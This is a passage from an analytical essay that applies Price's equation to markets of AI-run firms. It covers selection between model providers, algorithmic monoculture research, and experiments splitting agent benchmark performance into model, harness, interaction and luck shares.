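The gain between providers cannot continue indefinitely. Suppose the same fitness rule holds in later rounds, successors keep their parent's provider, and the market always has room for 1,000 shops. If we ignore the shops' own layers, C's share of the market grows from 20% to 67% after five rounds, 93% after ten and 99% after sixteen. The gain per round at first increases slightly, to 0.027 in the third round, because C's growth makes the market more varied, but it falls to 0.004 by the eleventh round.

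Once every shop uses C, the variance between providers is zero, and so is selection between them. The average has risen from 0.30 to 0.50, the level of the best model on offer. Further competition between the providers' customers cannot raise it, though stronger competition would have brought the market to 0.50 sooner.

Selection between providers can resume only when a provider supplies something new. If a fourth provider released a model whose users kept 0.60, and one shop in ten rented it, selection between providers would add about 0.0013 in the next round and the ceiling would rise to 0.60. If C altered its existing model instead, every shop would change together and the shift would appear in the transmission term. Either could happen without the provider intending to affect this trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses Price's equation to track traits that change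 during the later stages of a model's training even though nobody targeted them.

Selection among the shops' own layers also has a limit, which depends on why successors keep only 40% of a deviation. Founders may copy only part of the parent's instructions, so that the model's default behavior fills the gaps. In that case, each new generation loses 60% of what the shops' own layers had gained. If every shop also used B, and new differences kept the spread constant, the average would settle at about 0.303.

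Founders might instead copy everything, while 60% of the variance among one provider's customers was luck. The gain in the first round would still be 0.002. But the inherited part of that gain would carry over to the next round, and selection can keep adding to it while inherited differences remain. A single round of data cannot distinguish the two cases, although their results differ greatly over many rounds.

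### What the figure for providers means

The equation works for any grouping of the shops, so the 0.024 does not show that selection acts on the providers themselves. Grouping the shops by the first letter of their names would also produce a covariance between letters. Frank and Okasha both point out that the mathematics holds even for groups with no biological meaning.

Okasha discusses an example of Elliott Sober's in which an organism's fitness depends only on its own height. Groups with many tall members do better, so the covariance between groups is positive, but most biologists would say that no group selection is happening. Okasha prefers an alternative called contextual analysis, which predicts each individual's fitness from its own trait and its group's average together. Selection counts as group selection only if the group's average still matters once the individual's trait is known.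 The change due to selection is then

β₁ Var(z) + β₂ Var(Z)

where β₁ is the effect of the individual's own trait and β₂ the additional effect of the group's average.

In the example, a shop's fitness depends only on its own share kept, so β₁ is 2 and β₂ is zero. Contextual analysis therefore assigns the whole 0.029 to selection among shops and none to selection among providers. The analysis would show a provider effect if, for example, C also gave its customers discounts that helped them survive regardless of the share they kept.

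The comparison with height is imperfect because an organism that moves to another group stays as tall as it was, whereas a shop that moves from A to C starts to keep more of its surplus. Contextual analysis measures the provider's effect on a shop whose trait is held fixed, but in this market the provider mainly affects the trait itself. The 0.024 is best understood as the part of selection among shops that depends on differences between the models they rent. It is therefore the relevant figure for how much a shared model reduces selection, whether or not it is called group selection.

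Selection between providers can also disappear even when their models differ greatly. Frank notes that if limited space or resources fix the output of every group, little selection happens among groups. If each provider had only enough computers to serve its present number of customers, C's shops could not expand beyond 200 places. They would compete with each other for those places, and the market average would rise by only about 0.002 per round.

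### Grouping firms in practice

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the grouped equation to organisations that use AI. Its groups are instead teams, departments or whole firms, and their members are the people and AI agents inside them. The paper separates a group's performance from its fitness, since a department can be good at its work and still lose its budget. Fitness here means the group's ability to persist, grow and spread its practices.

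In this scheme, the term for selection between groups includes both the differences between poster shops that come from their models and those that come from their instructions. Separating the two would require adding providers as a level above the firms. The equation allows this because a group's transmission term can itself be divided into selection and transmission among the group's members.

Harré gives people and AI agents separate terms for selection within groups. He also adds cross-terms that pair the fitness of one kind of agent with the performance of the other. They would be positive if, for example, the most successful employees got the best AI tools. The cross-terms describe something useful about a firm, but an ordinary division of the covariance does not produce them, so the two sides of the equation may not be equal once they are included.

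Harré's basic equation also has no separate term for imperfect copying, and its averages count every group equally. In the example, counting the three providers equally would give a value of 0.031 instead of 0.024 for selection between them, because C has half as many customers as either of the others. Harré does not fit any data and lists how to measure the cross-terms as an open question.

Economists have measured the grouped equation in ordinary firms. Andersen (2004), in *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution*, calls its two parts a selection effect and an innovation effect. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, grouped Danish firms by industry, using records from 1992 to 2010. The trait was value added per worker, and fitness was growth in employment. The average rose by 3.42% between 1992 and 1999.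 Selection among firms in the same industry added 2.19 percentage points, while selection between industries subtracted 0.76, because workers were moving into service industries with low output per worker. An analysis without groups would have combined these opposing effects.

Holm also had to add terms for firms that enter and leave the records. The simple example has no entrants, since every shop in the new round descends from one in the old round. In a real market, some founders would start from scratch, and their shops would need an entry term.

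The measured contribution of selection also depends on the length of a round. Holm's total change from 2000 to 2008 was 16.80 percentage points. Selection within industries contributed 4.76 points when he treated the period as a single step, but 17.19 when he added up eight one-year steps. A firm's productivity in 2000 is a poor guide to its growth in 2007. AI-run firms might change their instructions every week, so annual figures could miss most of the selection among them.

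Selection can be strong even when the correlation between firms' productivity and their later growth is weak. In Denmark from 2007 to 2010, that correlation was only 0.03, yet selection accounted for 83% of the change in average productivity by the ungrouped calculation. Productivity varied so much between firms that even a slight tendency for the more productive ones to grow faster changed the average substantially.

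For AI-run firms, the easiest data to obtain would be the number of customers each provider has, the average and spread of the trait among them, and how many survive. These would be enough to calculate both selection terms if firms disclosed which models they use. The 40% would be harder to obtain because it requires records of which firm copied which. If firms grow as well as multiply, fitness must also include a measure of size, and Holm's measure, employment, wouldn't work for firms without employees. The choice of measure matters because Holm reports that studies that weight firms by sales find much weaker selection than studies that weight them by employment.

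The example also assumes that fitness changes linearly with a trait, with the same slope everywhere, and that the providers' models cause the differences between their customers' averages. The second assumption is more doubtful. Owners who want their shops to expand might choose C for some other reason and write thrifty instructions themselves. The market records would look the same, but a successor that copied only the contract with C would not keep half of its surplus. Separating the model's effect from the owners' choices requires an experiment that runs the same firm's own layer on several models, as researchers have done for some tasks.

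## How alike firms become when they use the same model

The worked example assumed that shops on the same model differed by only 0.05 in either direction, and selection among one provider's customers depends heavily on that figure. Researchers have begun to measure how much a shared model narrows such differences, though mostly in single decisions and pieces of text and not yet in whole firms.

This situation is usually called monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for cases in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends it to algorithms that are similar because they share components such as training data. The wider sense suits AI-run firms better because rival providers may build their models from much the same material.

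### Same model, same decisions, same fate

Monoculture can mean that firms use the same model, make the same decisions or get the same results, but the first doesn't guarantee the second, nor the second the third. Two poster shops that rent the same model will decide differently if one owner tells it to seek high margins and the other tells it to seek fast growth. Two shops can also make the same decision and get different results. If both order from the cheapest printer on the same morning, and the printer has room for one more job, only the shop whose order arrives first gets its posters.

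Selection requires that some shops do better than others because of differences they can pass on. The late shop's loss does not meet this requirement, because a copy of the lucky shop would be no more likely to arrive first next time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring has the same structure. Two firms each want to hire one person from a pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

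The algorithm's drawback falls on the firm that hires second. If both firms use it, the second must take the algorithm's second choice. With a ranking of its own, it would get that ranking's first choice, unless the other firm had already hired the same person. For two equally accurate rankings, the expected gain from independence is

E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the top two candidates in the second firm's own ranking, σ₁ is the top candidate in the other firm's ranking, and the last factor is 1 if the two rankings disagree about the top candidate and 0 if they agree. The gain is positive if a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second when the rankings disagree.

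Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if this condition holds, and a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it is less accurate, there is always some algorithm that is accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for the lost independence. For example, suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1, and each pair in the wrong order makes a firm's private ranking half as likely. The algorithm is slightly more accurate, so each such pair makes its ranking 0.46 times as likely. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

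| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, but two firms that use it get 2.236 each, slightly less than the 2.241 they would get if neither did. If successors inherited the method of hiring, selection would therefore produce a monoculture in which every firm is slightly worse off. In that monoculture, the firm that hired first would get a candidate worth 2.47 on average, and the other would get one worth 2.00. This gap is much larger than any in the table, but successors would not inherit it because it comes from the random order of hiring.

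### Shared components and shared mistakes

Bommasani and colleagues tested what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that decision-makers whose systems share parts will tend to fail the same people. They divided the proportion of people whom every system fails by the proportion expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if two shops with the same customers each mishandle 10% of them, and their failures are independent, we would expect both shops to mishandle the same 1% of customers. If the actual figure is 4%, the measure is 4% divided by 1%, or 4.

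Sharing training data generally made outcomes more alike. For instance, among models trained on records of 1,000 German loan contracts, those trained on the same records failed the same people more often than those trained on separate samples. The error rates were almost identical in the two cases, so testing each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how alike classifiers' failures were. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Those built on CLIP, a general image model, had fewer failures in common than those trained only on the celebrity photographs, although the hypothesis predicts that sharing a model makes failures more alike. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

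How the model was adapted also mattered. Outcomes were more alike when CLIP's weights stayed fixed and only a simple classifier on top of them was trained than when training changed all the weights. With the language model RoBERTa, a method that changed only 0.08% of the weights produced about as much variety as one that could change them all. A shop that only rents access to a model can't change any weights. It can still adapt the model through its instructions, but these experiments did not cover that.

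Renting models from different providers may add less variety than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but accurate models also agreed more with each other, even across companies. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are close to correct, which could explain part of the pattern.

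They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead ranked them with a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got no interviews.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider this kind of objection weak, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that did much to start the debate. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one, however similar the firms are. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, any given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings, or a third of them. If they rank separately, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also a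 third.

If a city has enough business for only 80 of its 100 poster shops, competition will close 20 whether or not the shops are alike. If the shops are identical, the closures don't select for any trait. Identical shops fail together only if something hits them all at once, as the blight hit maize in 1970.

### Similar wording and similar ideas

Models agree on multiple-choice tests partly because they are competent, but a request for a slogan has no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times. They measured the similarity of the answers with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Identical texts score 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above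 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Some of the examples are the kind of text an online shop needs. When asked to describe slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Two answers to the same request typically have a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. A score of 0.8 looks extreme only when compared with answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs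 of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Nobody knows whether people would be more varied than the models. The river is an old metaphor for time, and human writers might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants but discarded it because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

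In the same study, adding a line of instruction also changed the distribution of answers. The strongest rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Instructions may therefore spread firms more evenly over the ideas a model already tends to produce without adding many new ones.

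Evidence from real markets and workplaces is scarce, and it concerns people who use AI rather than firms run by it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines code that people submitted before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, many more of them used 42 as the arbitrary starting value for random numbers, and their code became more alike in syntax. The study found no comparable narrowing in the code's purpose. It also cites work on a digital art platform where image generators reduced some kinds of variety and increased others. If the same holds for firms, poster shops could sound more alike while still selling different things, and selection would lose little of the variation it acts on.

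### When it pays to be different

A poster shop that sells what every other shop sells has to split its customers with them, so it has a reason to be different. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Manish Raghavan in which players gain both from being accurate and from differing from their rivals. A player may then do better with more random output, or with a model its rivals don't use, than with the most accurate model. This incentive has limits. In Kim and colleagues' own simulation, firms made the best hires with the latest model from each company, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly picked models did.

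Copies of one model may be bad at differing from each other, even if doing so would be profitable. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour. Some participants could answer freely, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and some were rewarded for differing from one. The table shows how often partners gave the same answer.

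| Partners | Free choice | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Incentives affect how alike the models are. Copies of one model agreed less than half as often when they were rewarded for differing, though still about seven times as often as people did. The rate varied widely between models, with copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreeing only 11% of the time and copies of Gemma 3 agreeing 93% of the time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were better at differing than other models. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier.

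Copies of a model have trouble choosing differently from one another because nothing distinguishes them. Two copies of a deterministic program, given the same instructions, always make the same choice, while two players choosing at random among n options do so with probability 1/n. Ballestero and colleagues got better results when they told the models to list many valid answers and pick one at random.

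Using different models helped even more. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in prediction markets built from language models, where mixing different models reduced the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, more than any other remedy in the study. Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a stage of training that adjusts models towards answers people like. Ballestero and colleagues also cite field evidence from Cao and colleagues (2026) that access to generative AI has produced monoculture among cryptocurrency traders.

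### A market that breaks up a consensus

In a market, prices and queues can separate firms that start out making the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 shippers that each had a load to send every day for 30 days. A language model ranked three of the 20 carriers for each shipper, and the highest-ranked carrier with room took the load. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity.

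On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. In the set of carriers tested with all three providers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the same carrier most often. The share of first choices going to the three most popular carriers fell from 79% on the first day to 42% by the end of the month, compared with 18% if shippers had chosen at random. Capacity limits caused most of the fall, because rejected shippers had to go elsewhere, and prices affected how quickly it happened. As choices spread out, the average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96.

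Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect on the final concentration, unlike in the naming games and the prediction markets. Mixing models can spread demand only if they choose different carriers, and here the displayed prices and ratings led them all to choose the same one. Showing the agents how much room each carrier had left cut concentration by a third.

Every shipper in the main runs used the same model, but they did not all fare alike. Part of the difference was luck, since a random daily order determined who got the scarce places. Another part came from the instructions, which told each shipper to give priority to cost, reliability, capacity, a carrier's route specialty or a balance of these. In the last week of one run, shippers that put cost first paid an average of 0.50 per unit, and those that put reliability first paid 1.48. A delivered load was worth 1.2 per unit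 to the shipper, so the cost-conscious shippers gained 0.70 on each unit delivered while the others lost 0.28. (The simulation gave reliability no influence on whether loads arrived, so the extra money bought nothing.)

No shipper in the simulation could go bankrupt or be copied. In a market where both could happen, firms using the same model would have made a profit or a loss depending on one line of copied instructions. That is a large heritable difference, even though the firms began with nearly the same favourite carrier.

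### Firms that let AI choose their strategy

The freight agents chose only a supplier. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, an article accepted by the journal Strategy Science, models an industry in which each firm's AI agent chooses its whole business model. The agent has a catalogue of perhaps billions of possible business models and a forecast of what each would earn. It picks the one with the best forecast, observes the result and updates its forecasts, but it never learns what the business models it didn't pick would have earned.

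The article proves that the agents almost certainly reach a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent then predicts the results of what its firm actually does nearly correctly, and makes the best choice according to its forecasts. But its forecasts for untried business models may be badly wrong, so firms stop trying new ones long before they have tried the whole catalogue.

In the article's example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output, with costs of 10 per unit. Each can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Both firms' agents start with forecasts that favour 22.5 units, which earns each firm about 1,013 per period. If one firm switched to 30 units while the other stayed at 22.5, it would earn 1,125. However, both agents forecast only 778 from producing 30, so neither tries it and discovers that the forecast is too low.

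These two firms end up with the same strategy, as one would expect when their agents start with the same forecasts. The article also raises the possibility, without proving it, that firms with identical agents will settle in distinct and profitable positions, because firms usually have strong incentives not to imitate each other. This might happen by chance, since each agent learns only from its own firm's results, and a few early surprises could lead two identical agents to different strategies.

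In the model, a manager can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue, but she has little reason to do so while profits are high. The article assumes that only people can notice that a catalogue is incomplete, and leaves open how long that will be true. Some of its evidence, such as low AI scores on the ARC reasoning test, is out of date.

If each firm stops exploring early, selection between firms could become more important. An agent that never produces 30 units cannot discover that doing so is profitable, but a founder can compare the agent's firm with one that already produces 30 and copy the more profitable of the two. If all the agents have settled on 22.5 units, the founder has no firm with a different output to copy.

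Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining independent judgements and tends to favour known options over uncertain ones. They take these objections to monoculture more seriously than the complaint about exclusion. They reply that one could combine many algorithms into a single ensemble that performs at least as well as the separate ones, though they are unsure whether this is practical. An ensemble might well improve decisions, but it would not restore variation among firms that all rented it.

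### Copying a position without its profits

Suppose two shops with identical files each ask their model for a niche, and one gets railway posters and the other botanical prints. This difference comes from run-to-run variation rather than inheritance, but the shops' successors will keep these niches if founders copy the memory files that record the choice. The agents' positions in the Strategy Science model also depend on what they have learned. A clone would stay in its parent's position if it had its parent's records, but would begin the search again if its records were empty.

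A successor that inherits its predecessor's niche may not earn the same profits. Suppose a city spends 600 a day on railway posters and 400 on botanical prints, and the shops in each niche share its sales equally. If 50 shops sell each kind, a railway shop takes 12 a day and a botanical shop takes 8. Railway shops will leave more successors, but each new one reduces sales at the others. At 60 railway shops and 40 botanical shops, every shop takes 10 and neither niche has an advantage.

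Selection then maintains both niches. The shops still differ, and their successors still copy them faithfully, but the covariance between niche and fitness is zero. A market can therefore contain many distinct firms even though the traits that distinguish them evolve little further. For evolution to continue, shops must differ in something that helps in any niche, such as skill at bargaining with printers. A shop can get some of that skill from its own instructions and harness, but if most of it comes from the rented model, its rivals will have it too.

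## How much of an agent's performance comes from its model

A poster shop may bargain well because of its own harness and instructions or because of the model it rents. Researchers can separate these effects by running every model in every harness several times and comparing the scores. The model accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores in one such experiment from 2026 and 58% in another.

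### Splitting scores into four parts

Suppose a researcher runs a simulated poster shop twice with each combination of two models and two harnesses. The table shows the shop's daily profit in each run.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $47, $51 | $49, $53 |
| Model B | $61, $65 | $75, $79 |

The average of all eight runs is $60. Shops on model B average $70, which is $10 more, and shops in harness 2 average $64, which is $4 more. Adding both effects to the overall average gives an expected average of $74 for model B in harness 2. The actual average for that combination is $77, so the pairing adds another $3. Its two runs fall $2 below and $2 above that average.

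Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write this split as

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

where y is the score of one run, μ the overall average, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the harness, γ the interaction between the two, and ε the run-to-run variation. If every combination has the same number of runs, the squares of the four effects add up exactly to the total squared variation. Here the effects are 10, 4, 3 and 2 dollars in every run, up or down, and their squares are 100, 16, 9 and 4. The model therefore accounts for 78% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 7% and run-to-run variation for 3%.

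Any shop can get the model's share, which the provider contributes, by renting that model. The firm contributes the harness's share, and a successor gets it if the founder copies the harness. The interaction passes on only if the successor has both the same model and the same harness. In the example, harness 2 adds $14 a day with model B but only $2 with model A, so a founder who copied the harness but switched from model B to model A would lose most of its benefit. Run-to-run variation is luck, so copying doesn't pass it on.

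Profits at shops that rent the same model can differ only because of the harness, the interaction and luck. If founders copy harnesses perfectly, the heritability of profit, h, is the share of this variation that comes from the harness and the interaction. In the example, h is 25/29, or 86%.

### Three experiments that disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models on 100 tasks, each a repair to real software. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their scores on a coding leaderboard were almost the same, between 44.6 and 45.4. The three harnesses differed by design. The minimal one showed the model its whole history and could not retry a failed tool or check the result. The improved one summarised old steps, offered fewer tools and retried failures. The full one also made the model check its work at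 every step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance across harnesses averaged 18.48 squared percentage points when the model was held fixed, while the variance across models averaged 2.37, about an eighth as much, when the harness was held fixed. The harnesses added no knowledge of programming, but the full harness caught failed edits and broken tests before the agent submitted its work. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible repair and then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had done.

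The ranking of the models also depended on the harness. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and in six of them the two models switched rank between harnesses. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks and models of similar ability, and do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere.

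Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in all. All five models had downloadable weights, and the harnesses were finished products, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The tasks covered four kinds of work: doing clinical calculations, finding a fact in a long patient history, processing clinical data, and handling insurers and referrals through a web browser. The next table shows their results beside a four-way split of the coding scores above.

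| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Zhang and colleagues) | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |
| Clinical calculations (Wang and colleagues) | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Clinical data | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Web browser | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average of the four medical kinds | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

In the worked example of a market with three providers, 83% of the variance was between providers. The medical average is 58%, or about 70% excluding luck. Among users of a single model, harness and interaction together account for 57% of the remaining variation and luck accounts for 43%.

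That estimate of luck is probably too low, because three runs are too few for chance differences to average out, and some of those differences are counted in the other shares, mostly the interaction. The usual statistical correction cuts the interaction from 12% to about 6% and raises luck from 18% to about 27%. Luck also affects a score less when the score averages over more tasks. Each medical score covers 23 to 32 tasks and each coding score covers 100, which helps explain why the coding runs were so steady. On the clinical data tasks, even the best combination succeeded only a tenth of the time, so one lucky success changed a score noticeably.

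Much of the harness's effect in the medical experiment came from whether the agent answered at all. For calculations and patient histories, answer rates differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that agents answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. An AI-run firm could therefore gain a lot from a harness that only makes sure agents complete their tasks, such as sending an invoice.

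*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), also found that the model affects performance more than the harness does. Its tasks, such as extracting figures from company accounts or programming a machine tool, come from projects that experts had completed in their own jobs. Fourteen models in the same harness, OpenClaw, fully completed between 4.3% and 21.1% of the tasks, a spread of 16.8 points. The spread was 4.9 points across five harnesses running GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points across three running Claude Opus 4.7. Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of harness.

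The study did not run every model in every harness, so nobody can calculate the interaction between model and harness from its results, but there does seem to be one. The ALE-Claw harness scored higher than the Cursor harness with GPT-5.5 (23.0% to 20.7%) but lower with Opus 4.7 (18.4% to 20.4%).

The factor of three is open to doubt. The gap between best and worst tends to widen as more things are compared, and there were fourteen models but at most five harnesses. The harness comparisons also leave out GPT-5.4, which completed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex. That 13.3-point gap is nearly as large as the spread across models.

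### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible, because a share of variance depends on which models and harnesses are compared. Three models picked for their equal scores cannot differ much, and a harness with its safeguards removed will differ greatly from one with all of them. Wang and colleagues make this point about the ratio of 7.8.

The results of each experiment change in the expected direction when the comparison narrows:

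- Without the minimal harness, the ratio of harness variance to model variance in the coding experiment falls from 7.8 to about 3.3.
- On the patient histories, the same ratio is 0.64 with all five models but 1.45 with only the three that Wang and colleagues treat as their main ones.
- In *Agents' Last Exam*, the five best models in OpenClaw are only 7.0 points apart, about the same as the three harnesses running Opus 4.7.

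The model's share can even fall to zero if the harness makes all the decisions that matter. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found this in a test that requires an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the answer, and the scoring program checked the answer's format but not whether the records were correct. The test separated the models only when the researchers both left those decisions to the model and scored the records for accuracy. Eight models then ranged from 0.974 to 0.000 on a scale of 0 to 1.

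The rented model therefore matters less when an owner writes the shop's routines as ordinary software than when the owner leaves everything to the model. In the market, customers play the role of the scoring program. If they could not tell accurate work from well-formatted work, a model's accuracy would not help a shop survive.

The model providers' share of the differences between AI-run firms will therefore vary by market. It would be large where some firms rent the best model and others the cheapest. If nearly every firm rents one of a few leading models, most of the differences that successors can inherit would come from the firms' own layers. Competition would also change the share over time, because firms with the worst harnesses would be among the first to close.

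The harness's share of performance is the firm's own contribution only if the firm built the harness. Rivals can also install any of the five harnesses in the medical experiment, so choosing one is much like choosing a model provider. But these experiments leave out much of what a firm adds itself, because they give every agent the same task instructions and no customers or business history. Instructions alone can have a very large effect, as they did in the simulated market for arithmetic answers.

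### Models trained for many harnesses

Providers have a commercial reason to make performance depend less on the harness, because customers will run the model in their own harnesses. DeepSeek (2026) reports training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in several harnesses. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to good results when the model attempts tasks. DeepSeek ran it in several versions of Claude Code, two other outside harnesses and two modes of its own harness. It also merged versions of the model that had been trained in different harnesses.

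The finished model still did better in some harnesses than in others. Across eight set-ups, it solved between 65.5% and 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software test, and between 84.1% and 90.6% in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Its scores in four versions of Claude Code differed by less than 1.5 points on either test. DeepSeek regards this as good transfer between harnesses, but reports no comparison with a model trained in only one, so the effect of the joint training is unknown. The model's highest DeepSWE score put it first among the seven models in DeepSeek's comparison, while its lowest would have put it fifth.

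The best results on both tests came from harnesses with a single tool for running commands. DeepSeek's standard mode, which starts with 26 tools, did worse. This seems to conflict with the coding experiment, where the most elaborate harness did best, though elaborate checking is different from a long list of tools. DeepSeek had also trained the model extensively in its minimal mode, so familiarity may partly explain the results. A complicated harness that a firm has built up for one model may worsen the next model's performance.

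Owners can also adjust how a supplied model behaves without changing the harness. DeepSeek's model accepts a number from 1 to 100 that controls how much it reasons before acting, and a founder could easily copy that number from a parent firm. Raising this number from 25 to 100 increased the DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2%, a gain almost as large as the gap between the best and worst harness, but required roughly two and a half times as much output.

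Training may also move whole skills from the harness to the model. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model's weights. They expect this to change the harness's role without making it unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues likewise observe that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. Once a skill is in the weights, every customer of that provider can use it, and a firm that already had it in its harness loses that advantage.

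Joint training could considerably reduce the response to selection. Suppose it halved the combined harness and interaction share in the medical experiment, from 24 points to 12, and left luck at 18. Among users of one model, the inherited share of variation would fall from 57% to 40%. If fitness depended on the score as steeply as before, the response to selection would halve.

### How far identical agents diverge

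A simulated business shows the effect of luck better than a set of separate tasks, because an early accident can affect the rest of the year. In *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 (±$1,074) and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (±$2,094) over five runs each.

If the margins are standard errors, single runs had a standard deviation of about $2,400 for Astra and $4,700 for Opus, and luck would account for about three quarters of the variance between these ten runs. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the standard deviations are about $900 and $1,700, and luck would account for a little over a quarter of the variance.

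Suppose an investor starts five identical businesses on Opus 5 and clones the most profitable. With the larger standard deviation, the best of the five would finish with about $16,600 on average, more than the average business on Astra. But its clones would again average $11,182, because it was identical to the other four and did better only by chance.

Luck can also hide a real improvement. If a new harness raises the average profit on Opus 5 by 10%, and the investor compares one business using it with one using the old harness, the business with the old harness would earn more about 43% of the time with the larger standard deviation and 32% with the smaller. Across hundreds of firms such mistakes partly cancel out, so selection would still favour the better harness, but an investor with a few firms could easily copy the wrong one.

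Models can also differ in how much their results vary. In the test with trade records, GPT-4o had the fifth-best average of the eight models, but its worst score was zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, never scored below 0.787. A firm that one bad month can bankrupt may be better off with the steadier model, even if its average profit is somewhat lower. A successor on the same model would inherit the tendency to fail, although chance determines when each failure happens.

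### Scores, profits and self-perpetuation

All these experiments measure task success, which is only one influence on a firm's fitness. Sun and colleagues themselves complain that benchmark wins have accumulated faster than measurable change in major industries.

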